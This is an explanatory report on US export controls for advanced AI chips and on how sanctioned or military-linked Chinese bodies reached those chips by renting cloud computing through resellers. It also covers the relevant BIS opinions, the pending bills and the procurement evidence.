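# Remote cloud access to export-controlled AI chips by sanctioned and military-linked users

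## What is controlled, who is barred, and what a cloud provider rents out

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo, mainly to keep the chips out of weapons programmes and military intelligence. The restrictions apply to the physical hardware, so a company in Beijing needs a US licence to import a server built around the B200, a data-centre chip of the generation that Nvidia introduced in 2024. Until 19 November 2026, the same company could rent that server in a data centre in Malaysia and use it from Beijing over the internet, generally without anyone needing a US licence. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes this gap as one in which the chip stays outside China while its computing power goes in. A new rule now requires licences where a data centre supplies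 Chinese companies on a large scale, but it does not cover smaller rentals.

### What the export rules control

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The rules can require a licence for an export, which sends an item out of the United States; a reexport, which sends it from one foreign country to another; or an in-country transfer, which changes its user or use within one foreign country. Whether a licence is needed depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

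The EAR also cover many chips that never enter the United States. A Taiwanese factory makes most of Nvidia's advanced processors, but the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made chips that are made with US technology or equipment. The US government can therefore regulate a shipment of these processors from Taiwan to Malaysia.

In advisory opinions from 2009 and 2014, BIS took the view that renting out a chip does not count as any of the three events. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that shipping a machine abroad is an export, as is offering software for download abroad, but letting a foreigner use software on a US server with no means of downloading it is not.

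The two entries that matter most here in the EAR's list of controlled items are Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs) 3A090 and 4A090. ECCN 3A090 covers the chips, and ECCN 4A090 covers computers, circuit assemblies and components that contain them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2024) applies 4A090 to a whole machine if it contains even one such chip. Some servers fall under other entries, for instance because they encrypt data, so BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to those entries to cover any server that contains one of these chips. "Controlled chip" below means an advanced AI processor, or a server containing one, that needs a US licence to go to certain destinations or users.

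The main test for a chip is its total processing performance, or TPP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text that borrows the measure, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A "Mac" is a multiply-accumulate, the step in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Running an AI model consists largely of these steps. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate in trillions of steps per second, and the 2 accounts for the two operations in each step. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies.

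Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824.

Multiplying speed by bit length keeps a chip's rating from depending much on the precision at which its maker quotes speed. Del Sozzo (2026) observes in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that speed usually doubles when the bit length is halved, so the product hardly changes. Nvidia's B300 is one exception. It reaches about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 36,000, and about 14,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 56,000. When TPP varies with precision, the EAR count the highest value.

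They also count only "dense" operations. Recent Nvidia chips can skip part of the work when at least two numbers in every group of four are zero, and Nvidia's data sheets often advertise the resulting doubled speed. Using that figure in the formula would give the H100 twice its TPP under the rules.

The upper tier, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. The tier also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could get the same computing power by combining small, modern chips that each had a TPP below 4,800. A lower tier, 3A090.b, uses a similar pair of tests to cover weaker data-centre chips.

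TPP is a rough guide to what a cluster can do, because it measures speed under ideal conditions and leaves out memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can fetch data from memory) and how fast chips can pass data to each other. Del Sozzo finds that among each year's leading Nvidia data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025, 16-bit speed grew by 68.7 percent a year and memory bandwidth by 29.6 percent. But TPP can be added up across machines, and the November 2026 rule uses it to set a data-centre threshold of 12,000,000, or roughly 760 H100s.

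The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak for a full day would perform about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP. A cloud customer pays for speed multiplied by time, and can use many chips for a few weeks without buying them outright.

BIS controls these chips because of what they can be used to compute. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the first chip controls of October 2022, argued that AI models trained on these chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance technology. The November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), repeats the point about weapons and adds cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption and disinformation. (Following an executive order, it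 uses "Super Intelligence" wherever older rules used "Artificial Intelligence".) The core of the case for extending the controls to the cloud is that this reasoning applies wherever the chip is, since a model trained in Malaysia is as useful to a weapons designer as one trained in Beijing.

### Who is barred

The law distinguishes at least six groups among the users that news reports lump together as "sanctioned" or "military-linked", and some of these groups could rent chips openly.

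The broadest category covers any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, whether or not the company is named on a list. D:5 is the EAR's name for the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. These companies need a licence for a controlled chip wherever they want to install it. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this on 31 May 2026, after exporters had asked whether the requirement, which dates from November 2023, had survived later changes to the rules. So the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm could not buy the B200 server and install it in Kuala Lumpur without a licence, but it could rent one from a Malaysian company that had bought it.

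A licence requirement is less strict than a ban. In 2023 BIS set a presumption of denial for applications from these companies. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review. Whether a Chinese firm can buy AI chips therefore depends on which chips they are.

The remaining groups are defined by a government listing or by what they do. The Treasury keeps the SDN list of sanctioned persons, with whom US persons may not deal at all. BIS keeps the Entity List of organisations that cannot receive items subject to the EAR without a licence. The EAR also restrict military end users, such as armed forces, national police and companies whose work supports military uses. They restrict military-intelligence end users too, which are the intelligence and reconnaissance bodies of the armed forces. BIS names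 some of these organisations, but the restrictions also cover unnamed ones that fit the definitions, and exporters are responsible for identifying them. Under Section 1260H of a 2021 defence act, the Pentagon publishes a list of companies it regards as Chinese military companies.

The table gives the position before the November 2026 rule. "Goods" means items subject to the EAR, and "services" includes renting out computing power.

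| Status | What it forbids without a licence | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| On the SDN list | Both | Binds US persons, including US cloud companies |
| On the Entity List | Goods | Usually every item subject to the EAR; some entries are narrower |
| Military end user | Goods | The range of items varies by country |
| Military-intelligence end user | Both | US persons may not knowingly give "support", which includes services |
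| On the Section 1260H list only | Neither | Limits what the Pentagon may buy from the company |
| Unlisted, with headquarters in a D:5 country | Goods | Covers controlled chips worldwide; Treasury embargoes on Iran and North Korea bar services too |

An organisation whose Entity List entry covers all items needs a licence to receive an ordinary American laptop, but it did not need one to rent a server with eight H100s from an American cloud provider, as long as the provider had no knowledge that the work served military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The Section 1260H list barely restricts a company's access to computing power.

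Bans on providing services apply mainly to US persons. A Malaysian-owned provider with no American staff or owners is not a US person, but under many of its programmes the Treasury can sanction foreigners who help those on its list.

Treasury sanctions extend automatically to companies that are at least half owned by sanctioned persons. The Entity List traditionally had no such rule, so an unlisted subsidiary could buy what its listed parent could not. BIS added an ownership rule in September 2025, then suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Whether the Entity List restricts an unlisted subsidiary of a listed organisation has therefore depended on the shipment date.

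### What a cloud provider rents out

"The cloud" covers several arrangements, and they differ in who owns the chips and who decides what the chips do.

The lowest layer is space in a data centre, or colocation. The trade association INCOMPAS (2024) describes it as renting equipment, space and bandwidth from the data centre's owner. Usually the tenant owns and operates its own servers, including the chips, and the landlord supplies the building, electricity, cooling and network connection. Export controls still apply, because somebody has to deliver the chips to the tenant, and a tenant with a Chinese parent needs a licence for that in Malaysia just as it would in China. Colocation matters because many cloud companies are themselves tenants, so the owner of the building may have no dealings with the people who use the machines inside it.

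The next layers up are infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of computing power, storage or networking on which customers run their own software. In the simplest version, the customer rents whole physical servers for its exclusive use, installs its own operating system and logs in as administrator. The provider owns the chips, powers them and replaces any that fail. With enough of these servers on a fast internal network, the customer can train a large model, and until the contract ends, it is in nearly the same position as an owner.

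Virtual machines are the more familiar product. The provider runs software that presents part or all of a server to the customer as a separate computer with AI chips attached. The customer controls everything inside the virtual machine, while the provider controls the hardware and software it runs on. Customers can rent them by the hour. Sellers include the very large "hyperscale" operators, whose data centres each have 5,000 servers or more according to INCOMPAS, and the neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

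A customer that rents a bare server or a virtual machine chooses what program to run on it. The customer can load its own data, train its own model and copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, back to Beijing. It gets the model it wanted the chips for while the chips stay in the provider's rack.

Access to a finished model is a different product from access to compute, and figures for one are a poor guide to the other. A customer of a chatbot, or of a programming interface to a model, sends in text and receives text. The provider owns or rents the chips, operates them and decides which model they run. The customer cannot log in to the server or use it to train a model of its own design, although some providers will adjust an existing model on a customer's data. Model access may still be useful to a military user, who could have the model write software or summarise documents,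 but only within the limits of what the model can do and what the provider allows.

US law has also treated models separately from chips. In January 2025 BIS created a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS never enforced it, and according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule removed it. The control covered copies of the weights, which chatbot users do not receive.

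Before November 2026, the EAR already barred US persons from knowingly supporting military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction without a licence, including by renting out chips. For other remote users, BIS relied mainly on conditions attached to hardware licences. Under the January 2026 review policy, for example, applicants must list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are, and the recipient of the chips must screen out unauthorised remote users. BIS can impose such conditions only on shipments that need a licence, and a Malaysian company buying chips for a data centre in Malaysia did not need one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes more generally that chip controls assume restricted parties can be kept from equivalent computing power in the cloud, but do not themselves provide a way to do this.

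Renting has drawbacks that owning does not. The provider can end the contract, or a government can force it to. The customer has to keep its data and code on someone else's machines, in a country that may cooperate with the United States, which would presumably bother a weapons laboratory more than an online retailer. When the contract ends, the customer has no hardware to use for its next project. The underlying question in the dispute over cloud access is how much these drawbacks hurt a barred user who can rent chips but not buy them.

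## Why renting a controlled chip was not an export, and the bills to change that

BIS set out its view that renting is not exporting in two advisory opinions, letters in which it explains how the EAR apply to an inquirer's particular facts. It wrote both years before the October 2022 chip controls, and neither concerned AI.

### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

In October 2008 BIS received a letter about companies that had begun selling computing capacity over the internet. Their customers needed no technical expertise, and the companies could not see what programs the customers ran. BIS (2009) replied the following January that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

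The EAR apply to items such as chips, and a remote customer does not receive the chip it rents. It sends data to a computer that stays where it is, and gets other data back. BIS did allow for exceptions. If a provider sends its customer a program for connecting to the machine, and that program is subject to the EAR, the provider has exported it. The same applies to unpublished manuals and technical advice. But most connection software is open source, and the EAR do not cover publicly available software.

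The results of a computation also cross a border, so BIS had to decide whether anyone was exporting them. The EAR require an exporter to be a person in the United States, which rules out a customer outside the country. The provider is in the United States, but the customer gets the main benefit of sending the results abroad. BIS concluded that the provider is not the exporter, at least when it is not acting as the customer's agent, and so has no duty as an exporter to screen customers. It also does not have to ask their nationality.

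The 2009 letter also shows that BIS already had a way to restrict remote use. An existing licence exception let companies ship certain computers abroad without a licence, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, either in person or over a network. BIS decided that the condition did not apply to cloud services that spread work over many machines, where nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. That reasoning does not fit a modern AI cluster well, because when a customer rents 100 whole servers for six months, the provider can identify which machines that customer is using.

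The second opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), was about whether foreign government agencies could use restricted encryption software on a US server when they would have needed a licence to receive a copy. BIS said they could, because they downloaded nothing. It took the same view of servers abroad. A private company in most countries could receive the software under a licence exception and host it, and a government agency's use of it on that company's server was not a reexport. The Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant has the same structure, in which a company allowed to have the item hosts it and a customer not allowed to have it uses it remotely.

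Both opinions were narrow. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2012) told clients that such guidance applies only to the facts discussed. Export lawyers still came to treat the opinions as the general position, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that even the November 2026 rule narrows that position without overturning it. BIS now appears to take a stricter view of past rentals. The lawfulness of some is in dispute because, according to Morrison Foerster, the November rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely.

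For the same reason, the Entity List did not cover rental. It requires a licence when a listed organisation is a party to a transaction in items, for instance as buyer or end-user. The EAR define an end-user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item. A listed university that logs in to a server in Malaysia does not meet this definition, because it uses the chip without receiving it.

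### What was illegal all the same

Treasury sanctions apply to services as well as goods, and BIS pointed out in 2009 that a cloud provider might need a Treasury licence for some customers or countries. The Treasury had published nothing on cloud computing by 2012, so Morgan Lewis could only infer that the Treasury's likely concern would be a US provider serving someone on the SDN list.

Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what US persons do, whether or not an item moves. In the 2009 opinion, BIS accepted that selling computing capacity is a service and held that this section covers it. At the time, a US person needed a licence for any service that it knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Similar restrictions applied to nuclear weapons. In 2021 BIS extended the section to military-intelligence users in China, Russia and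 several other countries. It has also broadened the definition of "support", which now includes any service that the US person knows may assist or benefit the forbidden use.

The provider's liability then depends almost entirely on what it knows. Under the EAR, knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is the case, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A provider therefore cannot ignore a customer whose invoices go to a missile factory. But it had no general duty to look for such customers, and a provider with thousands of accounts and no view of the workloads could honestly know very little.

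The section also leaves out most military work. It doesn't cover conventional arms unless they count as missiles, which under the EAR include long-range drones. The State Department has separate rules on helping foreigners design weapons, which might apply to a provider that knowingly assisted such a project. But in 2012 Morgan Lewis noted that the State Department, like the Treasury, had not formally addressed cloud computing.

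Most foreign providers are not US persons, so section 744.6 does not bind them, but their chips can still be subject to the EAR. Anyone who ships such an item needs a licence if they know that it is for weapons of mass destruction or a military-intelligence user. The same rule covers transfers within a country, including a change in end use alone. If a Malaysian company bought servers for online retailers and then dedicated them to remote use by a Chinese missile programme, the programme would have received nothing under the 2009 reasoning. But the servers would have a new end use, and BIS could say that this change needed a licence.

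When BIS revised the chip controls in the Federal Register of 25 October 2023, it also asked the public how it should deal with IaaS, and gave commenters until 18 December. It left the 2009 position in place. In January 2024, the Commerce Department used different legal powers to propose that US cloud providers check their customers' identities.

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The same day, it published guidance on chips used to train AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS warned that exporters selling chips to foreign IaaS providers, providers that already held chips, and US persons supporting the training might need a licence if they knew that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.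 Training a model for a Chinese company was not enough by itself to require one. BIS was applying existing restrictions, and the main change was that a data-centre company could no longer plausibly say it had never considered whether they applied.

### Four customers under the old law

Suppose that in the summer of 2026 four customers each asked an American cloud provider for a cluster of H100s.

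The simplest case is a firm on the SDN list. A US provider that served such a firm, or a company half owned by one, without a Treasury licence broke the law even if it did not know who its customer was. The Treasury can impose civil penalties for an unknowing violation, but a criminal case requires wilful conduct.

A Chinese university on the Entity List was in a much better position. A provider could legally rent it the 800-chip cluster even if the provider knew that the university was listed and wanted to train AI models. The rental became illegal if the provider knew, or thought it highly probable, that the work would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. If the university's entry covered all items subject to the EAR, an engineer who emailed it an unpublished configuration guide may still have made an unlicensed export, even when the rental itself was legal.

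Renting through an unlisted front company would have given the university no legal advantage, since it could have rented under its own name. The front would have helped only with providers that chose to refuse listed customers, which the law did not require. If the front instead acted for an SDN-listed firm, an American provider was indirectly serving a sanctioned person and could face a civil penalty even if it did not know. If the front acted for a military-intelligence body, the rental was illegal only once the provider knew, or was aware of a high probability, that the customer was a front for one.

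The last customer is a military laboratory that does not say what the cluster is for. Whether the rental required a licence depended on the kind of laboratory. If it belonged to a military-intelligence service, the provider needed a licence if it knew who the customer was, whatever the workload. If it designed missiles, the provider needed one only if it knew something about the work. If it designed tank armour, the EAR did not require a licence for the rental even if the laboratory explained the whole project. In the first two cases, if the laboratory did not disclose the relevant fact and its account raised no obvious warning signs, the provider committed no violation because it lacked the required knowledge.

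A Malaysian provider with no US persons involved faced even fewer restrictions. None of the four rentals was directly illegal for it as a service. But it risked being sanctioned by Treasury if it rented to the SDN-listed firm, and it risked a dispute with BIS over its chips if it knew that the work concerned missiles or military intelligence.

A well-run American provider that followed the law would therefore have turned away the sanctioned firm, served the university, and probably served the missile laboratory without realising it.

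### Whether BIS had the power to go further

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, lets the government control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. It also lets the government control what US persons do in connection with certain weapons and foreign military intelligence, which is the basis of section 744.6. Renting a chip to a Chinese online retailer does not obviously fall under either power.

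Supporters of new legislation disagree about how large this gap in the law is. The advocacy group FDD Action maintains in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models on controlled chips remotely. Senator Dave McCormick's office makes a weaker claim in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access.

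The 2009 opinion interpreted the Export Administration Regulations as they stood nine years before the Export Control Reform Act. BIS can change its interpretation, though a court might not accept that logging in to a computer exports it. BIS can also limit remote access by controlling where chips are shipped, as it did in the November 2026 rule, which required licences for shipments to certain data centres.

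However, that method does not cover servers that stay in the United States. If a server goes from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia, nobody exports it, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a licence rule tied to those events does not apply when a Chinese company rents it. To control such rentals in general, and not just in the cases that section 744.6 covers, BIS would probably need either a new reading of "export" or a new statute.

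### The Remote Access Security Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the 2018 Act as a fourth thing that the government can control. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a network to access an item under US jurisdiction from a different location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously endanger US security or foreign policy. Commerce could then regulate such access, require licences for it and punish violations. In several places the text adds "including the provision thereof", so the provider could be liable as well as the user.

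"Under US jurisdiction" includes even an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and owned by a Malaysian company, because of the foreign direct product rule. The Act would therefore apply to foreign clouds as well as American ones, as long as they use chips covered by the EAR.

The definition covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". That is much broader than section 744.6, under which a merely careless provider commits no violation. Because these words describe the access, it is unclear whose carelessness counts. Another sentence keeps the existing intent standard for criminal cases, so negligence would presumably matter for civil penalties.

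The bill would not by itself make any rental illegal. BIS would first have to write regulations, and Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of the risk the regulations address, how they address it and their likely effect on the US economy, though the committees could not veto them. The text the House passed lists no countries. It covers any foreign person and lets the Secretary of Commerce choose the targets. Representative Michael Baumgartner described it differently in the House debate, saying that it defined remote access as access by persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

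The House has passed versions of the Remote Access Security Act twice. The first passed by voice vote on 9 September 2024, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*, but did not advance beyond the Senate Banking Committee before that Congress ended. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current bill in April 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

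The Senate has moved more slowly. McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill on 17 December 2025 with one more senator from each party (U.S. Senate, *S. 3519*, 2025). It went to the Banking Committee, and the House bill followed it there. The House bill was still in that committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*.

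### The defence bill and the Cloud Security Act

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and sponsors of stalled bills often try to attach them to it. In June 2026, Lawler offered the entire Remote Access Security Act as an amendment to the House version (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

A different measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, has got furthest. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, put it into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The act is mainly about sales. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, it would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-generation chips, including the B200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days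 to block licences for other advanced chips. But it now includes wording, backed by McCormick, on Chinese AI firms that remotely use advanced chips in overseas data centres.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the Act to the final defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chip-making machines. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed from congressional leaders. As of 4 December the leaders had not released the final text, neither chamber had voted on it, and none of the three bills was law.

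If the remote-access wording matches Faisal's description, it is narrower than Lawler's bill. It would cover data centres abroad, where the November 2026 rule already applies, but not the server in Virginia. It could still matter, because a later administration can withdraw a regulation much more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on 26 June 2026, would instead let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said that companies needed "legal clarity" before they could do this. He was probably referring to federal privacy law, which limits what some online services may volunteer to the government about their customers. The bill would not require any licence, and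 under the old law a provider could have used it to report a customer it was legally allowed to serve. It is not one of the three bills that Scott agreed to add to the defence package.

### Objections and replies

Twenty-two House members opposed the Remote Access Security Act, but nobody spoke against it in the debate. The industry's public opposition has mostly concerned chip sales. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that the two companies were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the defence bill's China provisions, including the AI OVERWATCH Act. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied that corporate profit risked overriding national security. Nvidia's position may have changed since. Faisal reports that at a hearing on 3 December, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting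 his bill and was now "saying you're for it".

Commenters on the October 2022 rule told BIS that if American products left a market, foreign and especially Chinese products would replace them. BIS answered in the Federal Register that it shared the worry about controls the United States imposes alone, and would keep them as focused as it could. The worry about replacement is only partly justified for cloud rental. A Chinese customer could not escape Lawler's bill by moving from an American cloud to a Malaysian one with Nvidia chips, but it could move to a Chinese cloud with Chinese chips. Whether that is a loss for the United States depends on how good those chips are and how many China can make.

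Some commenters also feared that smaller firms would not understand the rules and would refuse lawful business to be safe. BIS denied that its rules were so hard to follow, although it simplified some of them. This objection seems stronger for the cloud than it was for chips, because a chip exporter makes a limited number of large shipments, whereas a cloud provider may open thousands of accounts and rent machines by the hour. Liability for negligence would give the provider a reason to turn away any foreign customer that looked doubtful. The requirement that the Secretary first find a serious risk offers some protection, but how much would depend on the regulations.

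The sponsors' main reply is that the rules should be consistent. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." This is hard to fault as an argument about purpose, but it does not answer the practical objection that cloud customers can be harder to check. An exporter usually has a delivery address and a consignee to check, while a cloud provider may have only an email address, a payment card and whatever details the customer entered on a form.

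## How Chinese state-linked bodies bought time on American clouds through intermediaries

Chinese universities and state institutes have used resellers, companies that buy computing time and sell it on, to reach Amazon's cloud. The customer details a cloud provider collects may therefore be the reseller's. Most of the public evidence comes from tenders, notices inviting suppliers to bid for public contracts, although the earliest reports relied on company employees.

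### The first reports

In March 2023, five months after the first US controls on AI chips, the Financial Times reported that Chinese AI companies were renting chips they could no longer import. Its main example was iFlytek, a state-backed voice-recognition company on the Entity List since 2019. Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*, which excerpts the story, cites two employees as saying that iFlytek was renting access to Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100.

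The story also covered SenseTime, a face-recognition company that the United States blacklisted in the same year. *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get US Chips* summarises the findings, which were that SenseTime had allegedly bought hardware through subsidiaries not covered by the US rules, rather than renting it. SenseTime said that it complied with international trade standards.

It is also unclear whether an American cloud was involved in the iFlytek case, because Chinese companies rented out A100s too. AI-Galaxy in Shanghai, for example, had bought its chips before the ban and charged $10 an hour for eight of them. The American provider in the story was an unnamed company that offered Chinese firms A100s over the cloud. One of its employees said its lawyers believed the export controls did not limit cloud computing, which had been BIS's general position since 2009.

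Later reports named much larger providers. Osawa and Holmes found in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure were offering Chinese companies Nvidia servers in data centres outside China. TweakTown's *Loophole* relays a report that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was renting Nvidia chips in the US from Oracle, and that state-owned China Telecom was making similar arrangements with other providers.

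### The tenders of 2024

Reuters published the most detailed evidence on American clouds in August 2024, in *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024). The reporters reviewed more than 50 tender documents from the previous year and found at least 11 state-linked Chinese bodies seeking restricted US technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services (AWS), and all four went through Chinese intermediaries.

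Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* gives the individual cases. Eight of the bodies wanted computing power.

| Buyer | What it sought | Cloud named | Supplier | Sum in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Servers with A100s and H100s | AWS | Yunda Technology | 200,000 |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | Access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s (AWS disputes this) | AWS | Xiamen Hanwei Software Technology | 85,000 |
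| Zhejiang Lab | Computing for its own language model | AWS | None reported; the lab says it did not buy | 184,000 planned |
| Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) | 500 servers with eight A100s each | None | Hefei Advanced Computing Center | Not reported |
| Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) | One server with eight A100s for four months | None | Shenzhen Yunbing Technology | 196,000 |
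| Tsinghua University | At least 10 servers with eight A100s each | None | Beijing Parallel Technology | Almost 500,000 planned |
| China Coal Research Institute | Four servers with A100s | None | None reported; purchase unconfirmed | Not reported |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure, an academic database | Three-year account with access to A100s | None | Inner Mongolia Tongfang | Not reported |

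Shenzhen University's purchase is the clearest case of a state institution paying for restricted chips on a named American cloud. The university spent only about $28,000. At AI-Galaxy's price, which is almost exactly the rate SUSTech paid, that would have rented one server with eight A100s for just under four months. H100s would have cost more, so the university probably got less time.

The price makes the Fujian college's figure of 4,000 chips hard to take literally. At $10 an hour for every eight chips, 85,000 yuan would have rented the whole cluster for less than two and a half hours. The sum is consistent with AWS's account that the vast majority of the tender was for skills training and that the small cloud portion did not use restricted chips.

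USTC's request was much larger, at 500 servers holding 4,000 A100s. Their combined TPP would have been about 20 million, well above the 12 million threshold in the November 2026 rule, and at AI-Galaxy's price they would have cost about $3.6 million a month. Reuters could not identify the cloud behind the order. Judging by its name, the supplier may have run the servers itself in Hefei, in which case the order did not involve an American cloud.

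The other three bodies sought access to AI models. The National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA, which helps Chinese companies design chips, paid 600,000 yuan for an overseas AWS account to use Anthropic's Claude 3. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens, the units of text by which providers bill, for OpenAI models on Azure. The carmaker Changan looked for a reseller to set up similar accounts.

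AWS told Reuters that it complied with all applicable US laws, which is consistent with the tenders because the rentals were generally lawful. After Reuters contacted Amazon, the company added notes to dozens of Chinese-language posts saying that some services were unavailable in its China regions, and deleted several promotional posts without giving a reason. Microsoft did not respond. OpenAI said its services were not supported in China and that Azure's version operated under Microsoft's policies. Anthropic said it did not allow customers in China to use Claude, although Chinese companies' subsidiaries in supported countries could.

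Few of the buyers had a known military connection. Reuters linked only two of them to US export-control lists. The Commerce Department put USTC on the Entity List in May 2024 for acquiring US quantum technology that could help China's military and for involvement in China's nuclear programme. USTC had already issued its tender in March and found a supplier by April. SUSTech's computer science department rented the server, but its mechanical engineering department was the one on the Unverified List, a milder designation that requires extra checks from trading partners. WireScreen, a corporate-intelligence company, describes Tsinghua as having documented ties to China's defence establishment.

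Reuters reported neither a listing nor a military link for the other eight, but they may have had either, and even a clean record would not rule out military work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that some research institutions without well-documented defence links win contracts to supply AI products to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

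### Where knowledge of the user runs out

Shenzhen University ordered access to the chips through Yunda, an intermediary, which filled the order through an AWS account. Each party in the chain could see less about the user than the one before it.

A university may tell a reseller only what hardware its researchers need. Shenzhen University's tender did not specify a project, so Yunda knew who its customer was but could have filled the order without knowing what the work was for or whether anyone outside the university was paying for it.

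AWS could see an account, a source of payment and how much computing the account used. Reuters did not establish how Yunda set up the account, so it is unclear whether AWS could also see the university's name. If a reseller opens an account in its own name and hands over the login, the provider may know only the reseller. If the reseller registers the end customer, the provider can check that name against US lists. Nvidia sells chips to the cloud company and has no direct dealings with the people who rent them.

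Extra resellers make it harder for a cloud provider to identify the end user. In the USTC case, reporters who had the procurement documents could not tell which provider's cloud the Hefei supplier was using. That provider might have found it just as hard to trace the purchase back to USTC. Under the old law, an American provider was usually protected if it did not know who the end user was.

Even a provider that knows which university is the customer learns little about the work. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* looked at suppliers to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities with close ties to China's defence industry, all on the Entity List. Most of the procurement records did not show how the buyer would use the equipment. A graduate of Beihang University, one of the seven, said that the university certainly had military contracts but that they were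 a small part of its work.

### Evidence from military procurement

The PLA's own procurement notices are much better evidence of military interest in these chips. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) draws on more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 name a specific AI processor, and the A100 appears in 177. The buyers come from every major service branch. According to the New York Times' account of the same data, relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, some of the units seeking chips work on nuclear explosive simulations, war games and cyberattacks.

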